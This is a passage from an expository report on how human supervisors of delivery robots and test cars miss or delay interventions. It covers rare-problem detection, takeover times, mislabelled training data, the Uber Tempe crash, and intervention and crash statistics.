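Most search experiments show one picture at a time and require an answer to each. The robot's supervisor watches a changing scene and responds only when she objects to something. Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, point out that someone in her position can't end the search early, because the watch continues, and has no "absent" key to press by mistake. If stopping early and pressing the wrong key were the only causes of the low-prevalence effect, it should disappear in this kind of search.

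In one experiment, 44 students watched 35 discs that kept changing colour and pressed a key whenever one turned green. A disc stayed green for two seconds. Discs turned green 60 times in one 15-minute session and 10 times in another. In the session with 10, the students missed a larger share of the green discs and reacted more slowly.

In another experiment, people looked for both green bars and upright bars. There were always 70 targets, 60 of one kind and 10 of the other. People missed more of each kind when it was the rarer one, which general inattention can't explain. In a later experiment, Chan and Chan measured alertness by asking people to detect flashes, and found no difference between rare and frequent targets. A stricter criterion should have reduced false alarms, however, and rarity did not reduce them in the first experiment.

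Supervising a robot is harder in at least one way, because problems have no single colour to look for and the supervisor must judge what is about to happen. Song and Wolfe mention differences that help her. Real hazards often develop gradually, which gives a driver time to notice and slow down, and she may try harder because missing one has serious consequences. But they also note that hazards are far rarer on real roads than in their experiments, which probably makes the effect worse.

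The rates are hard to compare because continuous watching doesn't divide into natural units. If the delivery robot makes 1,000 manoeuvres in five hours and 20 are problems, its problem rate is 2% per manoeuvre but about 0.1% per second of watching. The supervisor would see four problems an hour, whereas Chan and Chan's students saw 40 an hour even in the session with rare targets. Laboratory miss rates can therefore show how an improving robot might affect the log, but they aren't enough to predict a particular supervisor's catch rate.

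### What the log shows as the agent improves

Suppose training reduces the delivery robot's problem rate from 10% to 1%, and its supervisor misses the same share of problems at each rate as Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers did. To isolate the effect of rarity, suppose also that she makes no needless stops. The table gives the results per 1,000 manoeuvres.

| Problem rate | Problems | Interventions | Missed problems | Catch rate | Chance of a problem after silence |
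|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 84 | 16 | 84% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 3 | 70% | 0.3% |

The better robot is safer, since the supervisor now misses 3 problems instead of 16. But she misses a larger share of them, so interventions fall by a factor of 12 while problems fall by a factor of 10. An engineer who measures progress by interventions overstates it by the ratio of the old catch rate to the new one:

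apparent improvement = true improvement × (old catch rate ÷ new catch rate).

Here the ratio is 0.84/0.70, or 1.2. Dividing the 7 interventions by the old catch rate of 0.84 still gives an underestimate, about 8 problems instead of 10.

An overstatement of 20% is modest and doesn't reverse the trend, but it grows as the robot improves. In Wolfe and colleagues' data, the miss rate rises by about 14 percentage points when prevalence falls from 10% to 1%. If it rose by another 14 points at 0.1%, the supervisor would miss 44% of problems. A hundredfold reduction in the problem rate, from 10% to 0.1%, would then reduce interventions by a factor of 150.

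The *Airport Scanner* results suggest a much larger distortion for rare types of problem. Suppose that the robot used to cut across a cyclist once in 100 manoeuvres and now does so once in 1,000. Suppose also that the supervisor, like the game's players, catches 92% of these problems at the old rate and 27% at the new one. In 10,000 manoeuvres, she would previously have stopped 92 of the 100 problems and missed 8. Now she would stop about 3 of 10 and miss about 7. Interventions would fall by a factor of 34, but nearly as many cyclists would be left in danger as before.

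Needless stops can hide the improvement instead. If the supervisor always stops 1% of acceptable manoeuvres, her total stops fall from 93 to 17 per 1,000, a factor of only 5.5. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers made fewer false alarms when targets were rarer, but Chan and Chan's did not, so an engineer can't assume that needless stops will decline along with problems. Reviewing the stops and counting only the justified ones is safer.

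Concept change would hide even more of the improvement. If the supervisor of the 1% robot caught all ten problems but had widened her idea of a problem and now stopped 3% of acceptable manoeuvres, she would make about 40 stops per 1,000, down from 93. Stops would fall by 57%, although problems had fallen by 90%. Her not intervening would be strong evidence that no problem had occurred, but the number of stops would make the robot look worse than it was.

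Training on interventions probably fixes common problems first, because they generate the most corrections. A robot with a 1% problem rate might then be left with ten types of problem that each occur once in 1,000 manoeuvres. If the supervisor's catch rate depends on how rare each type is, the 70% in the table would overestimate how many problems she stops.

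## Problems noticed too late to act on

Noticing a problem prevents harm only if the supervisor has time to act. The *time budget* is the time between the first sign of a problem and the harm. If the delivery robot turns towards a cyclist who will reach it in four seconds, the time budget is four seconds. *Takeover time* is the time a person needs to resume control of a machine. If takeover time is longer than the time budget, even a supervisor who notices the problem and judges it correctly will be too late.

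### How long people take to resume control

Most measurements come from research on cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then alert the driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It defines takeover time as the time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate if the driver turns the wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10%.

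An earlier review by Zhang and colleagues (2019) covered 520 cases from the literature. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Favarò and colleagues (2019) reported 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from those data, and they treat the gap as evidence that simulators and real cars can give substantially different results.

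Several things probably contribute to the gap. The manufacturers' drivers were presumably watching the road, whereas many simulator studies give participants something else to do, such as reading or watching a video. People also tend to take longer when they have more time. In one experiment, drivers took an average of 2.07 seconds when they had 3 seconds to respond and 2.98 seconds when they had 7, so a study mean of nearly 20 seconds may come from drivers who had no reason to hurry. Traffic matters too, since young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds on a busy one.

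Takeover times usually have a long tail, with most drivers responding within a few seconds but a fair number needing much longer than the average. A time budget based on the average therefore leaves the slowest drivers without enough time.

### Without an alert

These studies time drivers from the moment the car alerts them, so they leave out the time drivers would need to find the problem themselves. For example, in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025), 57 drivers did a memory task while a simulated car drove itself. The researchers had told them to take over immediately when the car beeped three times and displayed a message, which it did seven seconds before a collision.

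The delivery robot's supervisor often gets no warning, because the robot can only raise an alert about trouble it has detected. She has to spot the problem herself and decide that it is serious, which uses up some of the available time before she starts to act.

An attentive supervisor can still react quickly. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, the paper that introduced Sirius, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) estimated that the person supervising their robot arm took an average of 2 seconds to react after undesired behaviour began. That is shorter than Zhang and colleagues' average with an alert, but it comes from one operator who constantly watched the arm. Some of Victor and colleagues' test-track drivers reacted too late even with their eyes on the obstacle.

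Supervisors may also wait on purpose. In the driving experiments of *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, people sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes saw the car slowly making a mistake and waited to see if it would recover. Some took control too late to prevent a crash. The participants in *Q-OIL* tended to step in when progress stalled, which made them late because a stall takes several steps to become visible. The robot's actions when they took over were hardly worse, relative to the best available action, than its actions at other times.

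The time a person needs also depends on the hazard. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, compared takeovers in a driving simulator and found that drivers' manoeuvres took longer and varied more when the hazard was a pedestrian than when it was a crash scene ahead. Holding a conversation or doing a memory task made less difference. If the same is true of robots on pavements, average takeover times from motorway studies may underestimate how long a person needs to take over from one.

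### How many noticed problems go unstopped

Suppose that the delivery robot's supervisor has a median takeover time of 2.3 seconds, counted from the first sign of a problem she notices. Suppose also that her times follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, here with a standard deviation of 0.5. This distribution has a slow tail, and its mean is about 2.6 seconds. The share of noticed problems on which she acts too late is

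1 − Φ(ln(budget/2.3)/0.5),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With a budget of 4 seconds, this comes to about 13%. The last column of the table assumes that the robot takes another second to stop after she presses the button.

| Time budget | Too late, if the robot stops at once | Too late, if it needs 1 second to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 30% | 61% |
| 4 seconds | 13% | 30% |
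| 5 seconds | 6% | 13% |
| 7 seconds | 1% | 3% |

On average she responds well within the 4 seconds available, but she is still too late about one time in eight, and more than twice as often if the agent takes a second to stop. If she notices 69% of problems and acts on 87% of those in time, she catches 60% of all problems, as in the original example.

The calculation treats her takeover time as fixed, although people often hurry when they have less time, so it may overstate how often she is late when the budget is short. But drivers under pressure tend to overreact, according to the review by Liang and colleagues. They also found that the time budgets recommended in the literature exceeded the average takeover time by 6 seconds, since a driver needs time to steer or brake safely after her first input. A slow pavement robot needs a smaller margin than a car at 100 km/h.

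Some late reactions leave no trace in the log. If the robot passes too close to a pushchair for 2 seconds, the supervisor may notice, reach for the button and find that the danger is over. She then has no reason to press it, so the log looks the same as if she had approved.

### What delay does to the data

Even when the supervisor acts in time, her delay affects what an algorithm learns from the intervention. Suppose the robot records ten steps a second and she takes over 2.7 seconds after it starts to go wrong. If an engineer labels every step before she takes over as acceptable, 27 faulty steps get the wrong label.

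In the delivery robot's log, the 12 problems she stopped would account for 324 wrongly labelled steps. If the eight problems she missed lasted 4 seconds each, they would add another 320, so about half of the wrong labels would come from problems she caught. The wrong labels would be only a small share of the roughly 180,000 steps in a five-hour session, but they would include nearly every example of how the robot's mistakes begin.

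Methods that learn only from the supervisor's corrections, such as HG-DAgger, avoid these wrong labels, but delay still affects them. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* gives the example of a robot that veers off its path. If the expert takes over just before the robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. The paper tested this effect on HG-DAgger with a simulated humanoid and a simulated expert, using datasets that each contained the same amount of expert control.

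| Average delay of the expert | Reward | Failure rate relative to low delay |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 1 |
| Average | 3,714 | 2.0 |
| High | 3,343 | 3.1 |

In RLIF, a late takeover also puts the −1 penalty on a step long after the mistake began. Experiments with simulated reaction delays in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* help to examine this effect.

### Relabelling the steps before an intervention

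The simplest repair is to label every step in a fixed window before each intervention as bad, as EIL does. The window's length is hard to choose because the supervisor's delay varies. The table uses the log-normal delays from the example above, at ten steps a second, and assumes that every step between the first sign of a problem and the takeover is faulty.

| Window | Delays it covers in full | Faulty steps left outside, on average | Acceptable steps inside, on average |
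|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | under 1% | 21 | 0 |
| 30 steps | 70% | 4 | 8 |
| 52 steps | 95% | 1 | 27 |

If the window is too short, most of the mistake still counts as acceptable behaviour. If it is too long, the robot learns to avoid things it was doing well. A delivery robot might become reluctant to approach crossings because many of its approaches ended in a stop. Needless stops make this worse. Ten of the 22 stops in the robot's log were needless, so about 60% of the steps in the 30-step windows would be acceptable behaviour labelled as bad. Reviewing the stops first would remove most of these errors.

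*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* tested EIL, which assumes that steps without an intervention are good, using windows of 5 and 30 steps before a takeover. Labelling the whole 30-step window as bad worked poorly, and so did labelling everything outside the chosen window as good. The paper concludes that the steps before a takeover were of mixed quality, and its final setup labelled only the steps outside the 30-step window as good. Even then, EIL's policy crashed or left the road in every run on a simulated motorway, compared with 85% of runs for HG-DAgger. The paper attributes this to EIL's assumption, which made it too optimistic when interventions came late. On a simulated roundabout, however, EIL failed slightly less often than HG-DAgger, so delay doesn't always cancel the benefit of learning from steps where nobody intervened.

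Sirius takes a more cautious approach. It puts the robot's steps just before each takeover in a separate "pre-intervention" class and gives them zero weight, so the policy neither copies them nor learns to avoid them, though it still copies the robot's other actions. When Liu and colleagues treated the pre-intervention steps like any other robot actions, the policy did worse on two simulated tasks. A pre-intervention window that is too long only discards some good examples, but if it is too short, the policy still copies the start of the mistake. They set the window at 15 steps to match their operator's 2-second reaction time, and the right length for a slower or more tolerant operator could be quite different.

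Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, try to recover what the robot should have done during the delay before the expert intervened. In one sequence from their driving simulator, the car was already out of its lane in the first picture, but the expert didn't steer it back until the fourth. Their method, *backtracking*, keeps the last M steps in memory. When the expert intervenes, it replaces the recorded actions with values spaced evenly between the robot's action M steps earlier and the expert's correction. If M is 5, the robot was steering straight five steps ago and the expert now steers 10 degrees left, the program changes the four actions in between to 2, 4, 6 and 8 degrees left. It then adds them to the training data as if the expert had taken them.

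Backtracking assumes that the robot's action M steps before the expert intervened was a good one. If M is too small, the robot was already making the mistake, and the new actions start from a bad one. If M is too large, the program rewrites good actions and teaches the robot to turn too early. Spreading the change evenly over those steps is also a guess, because an expert who swerves at the last moment might have braked gently if she had acted sooner, and mixing driving straight with swerving doesn't produce braking.

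Bi and colleagues also propose a way to reduce the effect of delay without rewriting actions. One part of the policy predicts a goal, the situation the car should reach k steps later, and another part chooses actions to get there. When a correction comes late, the car is often back in its lane by the end of those k steps, so the goal is right even if the actions on the way were not. This works best when k is large, but a large k makes it harder to learn which actions lead to the goal. In their experiments, a policy trained this way on interventions learned faster and ended up performing better than one trained on demonstrations. That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from handling the delay.

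### Asking the supervisor how late she was

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* proposes LfDI, a method in which the supervisor rates how late each intervention was on a four-point scale. A rating of 1 means the agent had made a minor mistake, and 4 means it had already crashed or she could no longer prevent it from failing. She can give the ratings afterwards, so they needn't distract her while she watches.

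The program then compares 30-step segments of the record. It counts a segment that ended in an intervention as worse than one that didn't only if the supervisor was at least as strict while watching the second segment. A segment that a distracted supervisor let pass therefore doesn't rank above one that an alert supervisor stopped. From many of these comparisons, the program estimates how bad each step was, so it doesn't have to treat every step in the window as equally bad.

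On the simulated motorway, LfDI's policy crashed or left the road in 34% of runs. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's own ratings with the delay they had asked her to aim for, the figure rose to 58%, which was still better than the other methods. At a simulated junction the advantage was small, 40% against 45% for HG-DAgger. The motorway test used more than 2,200 interventions, far more than most supervisors of a good robot would make. The ratings also can't help with problems the supervisor never noticed, because she has no delay to report.

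A window that suits a new robot can become too short as the robot improves. LfDI raised the supervisor's tolerance during training, to mimic a person who comes to trust the robot to recover from minor errors. Chan and Chan's participants also reacted more slowly when targets were rare. If the median delay in the example doubled to 4.6 seconds, a 30-step window would fully cover only about 20% of delays, down from 70%.

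## What test cars and their safety drivers show

Much of the evidence on missed and late interventions comes from laboratories and simulators. Companies that test automated cars on public roads employ *safety drivers*, who sit in the car and take over when the automation makes a mistake. Some of these cars film the driver, so it is possible to check what she was doing when she did not intervene. The most thoroughly documented case is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

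### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the drive from the car's data and cameras. The safety driver was alone in the car and had last switched the system on 19 minutes and 12 seconds before the crash.

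| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down at the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classed her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Kept changing its classification and planned no braking for her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent and held back its brakes | Looking down |
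| About 1 | Still holding back its brakes | Looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Began to steer left |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Whenever the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving into the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Once the system detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether.

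Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own automatic braking whenever it was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, its braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. That night, the car relied on the safety driver for emergency braking and alerted the driver a fifth of a second before impact.

NTSB investigators found that the safety driver would have had a clear view of the pedestrian for the whole 5.6 seconds, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Those 5.6 seconds are about twice the average takeover time in the review by Zhang and colleagues. The car's behaviour was therefore a problem in the sense used here, and the safety driver missed it because she wasn't looking.

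Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In about the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. She later told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no input from her.

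### The drive as training data

If a learning algorithm had used this drive, recording ten steps a second, it would have stored about 11,500 steps without an intervention between when the safety driver switched the system on and when she turned the wheel.

HG-DAgger would discard those steps and learn from the safety driver's swerve and braking, which both came too late to help. RLIF would give every step a reward of 0 except the one just before she turned the wheel, when the collision was already unavoidable. EIL with a three-second window would mark the last 30 steps as bad. It would mark the 26 before them as good enough, although the car had already detected the pedestrian and was misreading her.

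Few of the labels would be wrong, but the wrong ones would be on the seconds that mattered most for the car's learning, as with the delivery robot's late stops.

An earlier part of the trip is a clearer example of driving from which a learner can infer little. About 23 and a half minutes before the crash, on the car's first loop of the route, the safety driver looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same section of road. A car at 45 mph covers more than 500 metres in that time. Nobody stepped into the road, so a log of interventions would contain one more uneventful pass of the place where the pedestrian later died.

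Uber could also have mistaken other signals for approval. It asked its safety drivers to mark unusual behaviour by tapping the tablet, and this driver marked nothing after she switched the system on for the last time. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no disciplinary record and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Across all its test sites, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents since September 2016, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

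For all or part of that time, depending on when its designers last changed the software, the system was unprepared for people crossing mid-block. Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. The drivers may have taken over, or the pedestrians may have kept out of the way. Someone looking only at a tally of crashes couldn't distinguish these possibilities from a car that handled pedestrians well.

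A camera filmed Uber's drivers, so the company could have checked whether they were watching the road. But it seldom reviewed the video, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 drivers who had broken its rule against using phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's video before the crash. A few months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in the car to note unusual events.

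The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* names the safety driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to address automation complacency as contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and monitored their attention in real time. Those measures greatly reduce the chance that nobody is watching, but they don't show how many problems the drivers catch.

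### Drivers over weeks and months

The NTSB described the driver's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. One crash can't show how her habits developed, and she had put the phone in place before the drive began. Studies that film ordinary drivers for weeks tell us more about habits. These studies cover *partial automation*, which steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead while the driver has to keep watching.

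In one such study, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts and filmed them for a month. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, took part in the study, published as *Disengagement from Driving when Using Automation during a 4-Week Field Trial*. Ten volunteers drove a Range Rover whose cruise control kept its distance from the car ahead. The other ten drove a Volvo that could also keep itself in the centre of its lane.

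The researchers counted a driver as disengaged if she took both hands off the wheel or attended to something other than driving, such as a phone. After a month with the Volvo's lane-centring system, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they had been at the start. Once they were used to the system, they were also about 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

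These ratios are rough because the study had ten drivers for each car. Drivers who took both hands off the wheel also didn't necessarily miss problems, since they could still watch the road. The study does show that the change happened over weeks of normal use, which laboratory sessions of an hour or two can't establish.

*A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) analysed camera data on where drivers looked before and after they switched off Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. It covered 290 occasions on motorways, none of them critical. Drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time while Autopilot was on than after they had switched it off. With Autopilot on, they also looked less at things that mattered for driving, such as mirrors, and more at the area around the centre console, where 22% of their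 glances lasted more than 2 seconds. They didn't make up for this with longer looks at the road.

These drivers had already decided to take over, or were about to, so they were perhaps more alert than they would be in the middle of a long uneventful stretch.

### Evidence that drivers stay vigilant

Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. They filmed Tesla owners over 323,384 miles of everyday driving, about 35% of it with Autopilot on. They assessed *functional vigilance*, meaning whether drivers noticed and dealt with situations that Autopilot might not handle. This is closer to the catch rate than any measure of gaze.

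One study of Autopilot examined 18,928 occasions when the system was switched off and classed 8,682 of them as tricky, because something in the situation called for the driver to take over. The researchers judged that drivers used Autopilot for much of their driving and still remained functionally vigilant. They concluded that the loss of vigilance common in research on automation is not inherent to driving with this kind of assistance.

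The result deserves weight because the drivers were using their own cars on their own journeys, for far longer than experiments last. It also fits Moray and Inagaki's argument about sensible monitoring. A driver who has learned where Autopilot struggles can look away on an empty stretch and look up before a difficult junction, so she would take over well despite scoring badly on gaze.

But the study's main data are occasions when drivers took over. If Autopilot made a mistake, the driver didn't notice and no crash followed, Autopilot stayed on and the researchers had no switch-off to examine. A sample of takeovers can show that drivers handled thousands of difficult situations, but it can't show how many they missed, and calculating a catch rate requires both numbers. It is like studying only the 12 justified stops in the delivery robot's log and finding that the supervisor had responded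 to all of them.

Autopilot also needed help often, and people tend to monitor a machine less well as it becomes more reliable, so the finding may not apply to a car that errs once in thousands of miles. The owners had volunteered and knew there were cameras in the car, which may have made them more careful than other drivers, though the effect of cameras usually fades over months.

Until the last seconds of her trip, Uber's safety driver would have passed a test based only on takeovers. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert because it was about to hand back control, and she took the wheel 3 seconds later. The video shows how much of the rest of the drive she spent looking at her console, which the takeover could not show.

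### California's disengagement reports

The best-known public figures on interventions in test cars come from California. From 2015, the state required companies testing automated cars on its roads to report their *disengagements* and the miles they had driven each year. A disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because the test driver had to take immediate control to operate the car safely. Some takeovers did not count, such as switching the system off at the end of a route.

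The count therefore depended on both the driver's decision whether to take over and the company's later decision whether safety had required it. The company's decision could greatly change the count. Apple's report for 2018 listed 69,510 disengagements in 79,745 miles, nearly one per mile, but classed only 28 as "important", meaning that the car might otherwise have had a safety-related event or broken a traffic rule.

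In 2017 Waymo, the automated-driving company that grew out of Google, reported 63 disengagements in about 353,000 miles. In 2018 it reported 114 in about 1.27 million miles. The rate fell by half, from one in 5,600 miles to one in 11,200.

The cars probably did improve, but the figures alone don't show by how much. If the company reports a share k of justified takeovers, and drivers make no needless ones, then

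reported rate = problems per mile × catch rate × k.

The same halving would have occurred if the problem rate had stayed the same and the catch rate had fallen from 80% to 40%, or if Waymo had excluded half of the takeovers it used to report. The catch rate could have changed for any of the reasons in the earlier sections. Waymo also drove 3.6 times as many miles in 2018, and if the extra miles were on quieter roads, the cars would have met fewer difficult situations per mile.

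The reports also give companies a poor incentive. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt tests more safely than one that tells them to wait and see, but it reports more disengagements. Comparisons between companies are even weaker than comparisons over time, because companies differ in their cars, routes, drivers and interpretations of the rule.

A very high intervention rate is still informative. A car that needs its driver to take over every few miles for safety isn't ready to drive alone, however the company counts interventions. A very low rate could mean that the car is good or that its drivers and analysts rarely object.

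### Robotaxis with a monitor aboard

A justified takeover counts as a disengagement, but a problem the safety driver misses may cause a crash and appear in crash reports instead. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes that cause certain damage or injury if the automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before. The IIHS describes this as the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

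Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee called a safety monitor in the car. For almost a year it asked NHTSA to withhold the written accounts of every crash. It made them public in May 2026, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* summarised each one. All 17 crashes took place between July 2025 and March 2026 with a monitor aboard. The table groups them by cause.

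| What happened | Crashes | Speed of the Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward | 7 | 0–2 mph |
| The system drove into a stationary object | 5 | 1–18 mph |
| A remote operator drove into an object | 2 | 8–9 mph |
| A car reversed into a moving Tesla | 1 | 6 mph |
| A dog ran into the road | 1 | 27 mph |
| A tyre punctured and touched a kerb | 1 | 17 mph |

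A monitor could have done little in most of the 17 crashes. A person in a car waiting at a red light can't prevent a truck from hitting it from behind, so the seven crashes of that kind provide almost no evidence about either the software or the supervision.

The five collisions with stationary objects are more relevant. The cars hit a metal chain across the entrance to a car park, a trailer hitch that stuck out into a street, an electrical pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck. Electrek's summaries don't mention any attempt by the monitors to stop the cars. The monitors may have expected the car to stop, reacted too late, or failed to see the objects, some of which would have been hard to see from inside. In each case, the car was probably making a mistake in the last moments before contact without the monitor intervening.

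None of the five crashes caused an injury, and all but one happened at 6 mph or less. A monitor might reasonably let a car reverse slowly towards an empty parking space. The crashes don't show that monitors fail when the danger is serious.

What the monitor could do also matters. Tesla started the Austin service with monitors in the front passenger seat, from which a person can stop the car but can't easily steer it. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor behind the wheel in the two crashes that involved remote driving. The federal data don't settle where a monitor sat or what they could do. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), Tesla often left the field for the type of driver or operator blank. The written accounts are a better source, but outsiders had little to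 go on until Tesla released them. The March 2026 account that EVwire reproduces states that a monitor was in the car.

The number of robotaxi crash reports has since grown to 43, with a median speed of 1 mph before the crash and a maximum of 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, which summarises Electrek. Some of these cars had nobody from Tesla aboard. In August 2026, a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, drove into a large water-filled pothole at 5 mph with a monitor aboard, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*.

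Four other Cybercabs crashed in September 2026 with human test drivers at the wheel. One hit a passenger car on a motorway in Philadelphia at 53 mph, and two of the other crashes caused minor injuries. Tesla withheld the written accounts of all four, so it isn't possible to tell whether the test drivers tried to intervene or whether the other vehicles were at fault.

### What is missing from the crash data

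To estimate how often a car errs, you need to know how far it drove. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* states that companies don't have to submit how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, and that NHTSA has not adjusted the crash counts for either. One company can have more crashes than another because its cars drive more.

Tesla's robotaxis covered 3.1 million miles with no safety employee aboard between 22 January and 18 October 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*. AutoGuide notes that this total excludes miles driven with safety monitors. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* adds that it omits the San Francisco Bay Area, where the law requires a safety driver. Tesla's published mileage therefore can't be used to calculate a crash rate from the 17 crashes with a monitor aboard.

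Even with the right mileage, there would be no catch rate, because the crash data leave out the problems that monitors stopped in time. Most missed problems also end without a crash, so the number of crashes is

crashes = miles × problems per mile × (1 − catch rate) × h,

where h is the chance that a missed problem ends in a reportable crash. Suppose, for illustration, that h is one in 20. The five collisions with stationary objects would then imply about 100 missed problems. If the monitors had also stopped 900 problems, their catch rate would be 90%. If they had stopped 25, it would be 20%. The same five crashes fit both.

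California's reports contain the miles and the takeovers, and the federal data contain the crashes. Combining them for the same cars and period would narrow the range considerably, but someone would still have to estimate h, for example by reviewing a random sample of video for problems that nobody stopped.

A car could speed past a school many times without crashing, and if a monitor aboard let it continue, those drives would appear in neither the crash data nor a count of takeovers. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The opening document, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

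## Remote operators and people who supervise several robots

A safety driver feels the car brake and can turn her head to look down a side street, but the delivery robot's supervisor has only the pictures its cameras send. Controlling or supervising a machine from a distance is called *teleoperation*. It makes several steps between looking and acting harder, and it lets an employer give one person several machines to watch, which isn't possible from a driver's seat.

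### What distance takes away

A remote operator sees each event slightly late, and her command takes time to reach the robot. Both delays reduce her time budget. In the earlier example, a supervisor with a budget of 4 seconds acted too late on 13% of the problems she noticed. A total delay of 150 milliseconds would raise that to 15%, and half a second to 20%.

Delay also makes a vehicle harder to steer. In one experiment, a half-second delay cut people's speed by 30% and more than doubled how far they strayed from their path (cited in Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025, *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*). When the delay exceeds about 200 milliseconds, operators tend to move a little, wait to see the result, and move again.

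Musicant and colleagues tested a shorter delay, 150 milliseconds, which they describe as typical of 4G and 5G networks. Twenty-nine students drove a simulated car through a town with pedestrians, traffic lights and vehicles to overtake. None crashed with a delay of 50 milliseconds, three crashed at 150 milliseconds, and three crashed at 150 milliseconds when the screen also showed the car's predicted position. The differences in crashes were not statistically significant, and the longer delay didn't reliably change driving times or workload. The researchers concluded that people tolerate such delays well, but the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial increase in crashes. Zero crashes in 29 drives is compatible with a crash rate of up to about 10% per drive. The simulated delay was also constant, while delays on real networks vary. Companies that operate automated vehicles each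 set their own limit on acceptable delay, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Remote drivers also lose the sense of motion, and the camera picture can distort distances. The best evidence of how this affects real driving comes from Vay, whose staff drive cars remotely through Las Vegas. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, analysed 14,292 km driven by 25 trainees with a safety driver in the car. The safety drivers intervened 183 times because of the trainee's driving, or about once every 78 km. In 104 cases the trainee had committed a minor traffic violation or would have forced other road users to react. Only two cases involved a significant chance of damage. The intervention rate fell sharply over a trainee's first 400 km and then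 levelled off.

Of 19 remote drivers who answered a questionnaire, 11 named braking as a challenge. They found it hard to judge speed, distance and pedal pressure. Vay's screens show the forces of braking and acceleration because the driver can't feel them.

Vay's trainees drove in daylight and dry weather on streets with a limit of 35 mph or less, and Hans works for the company. The count of 183 also leaves out any mistakes the safety drivers missed. In a separate 2,644 km of driving, 20 people with varying experience braked harshly 558 times, or about 21 times per 100 km, compared with 1.3 interventions per 100 km in the trainees' data. Most harsh braking isn't dangerous enough to count as a problem, but it shows difficulties that intervention records leave out.

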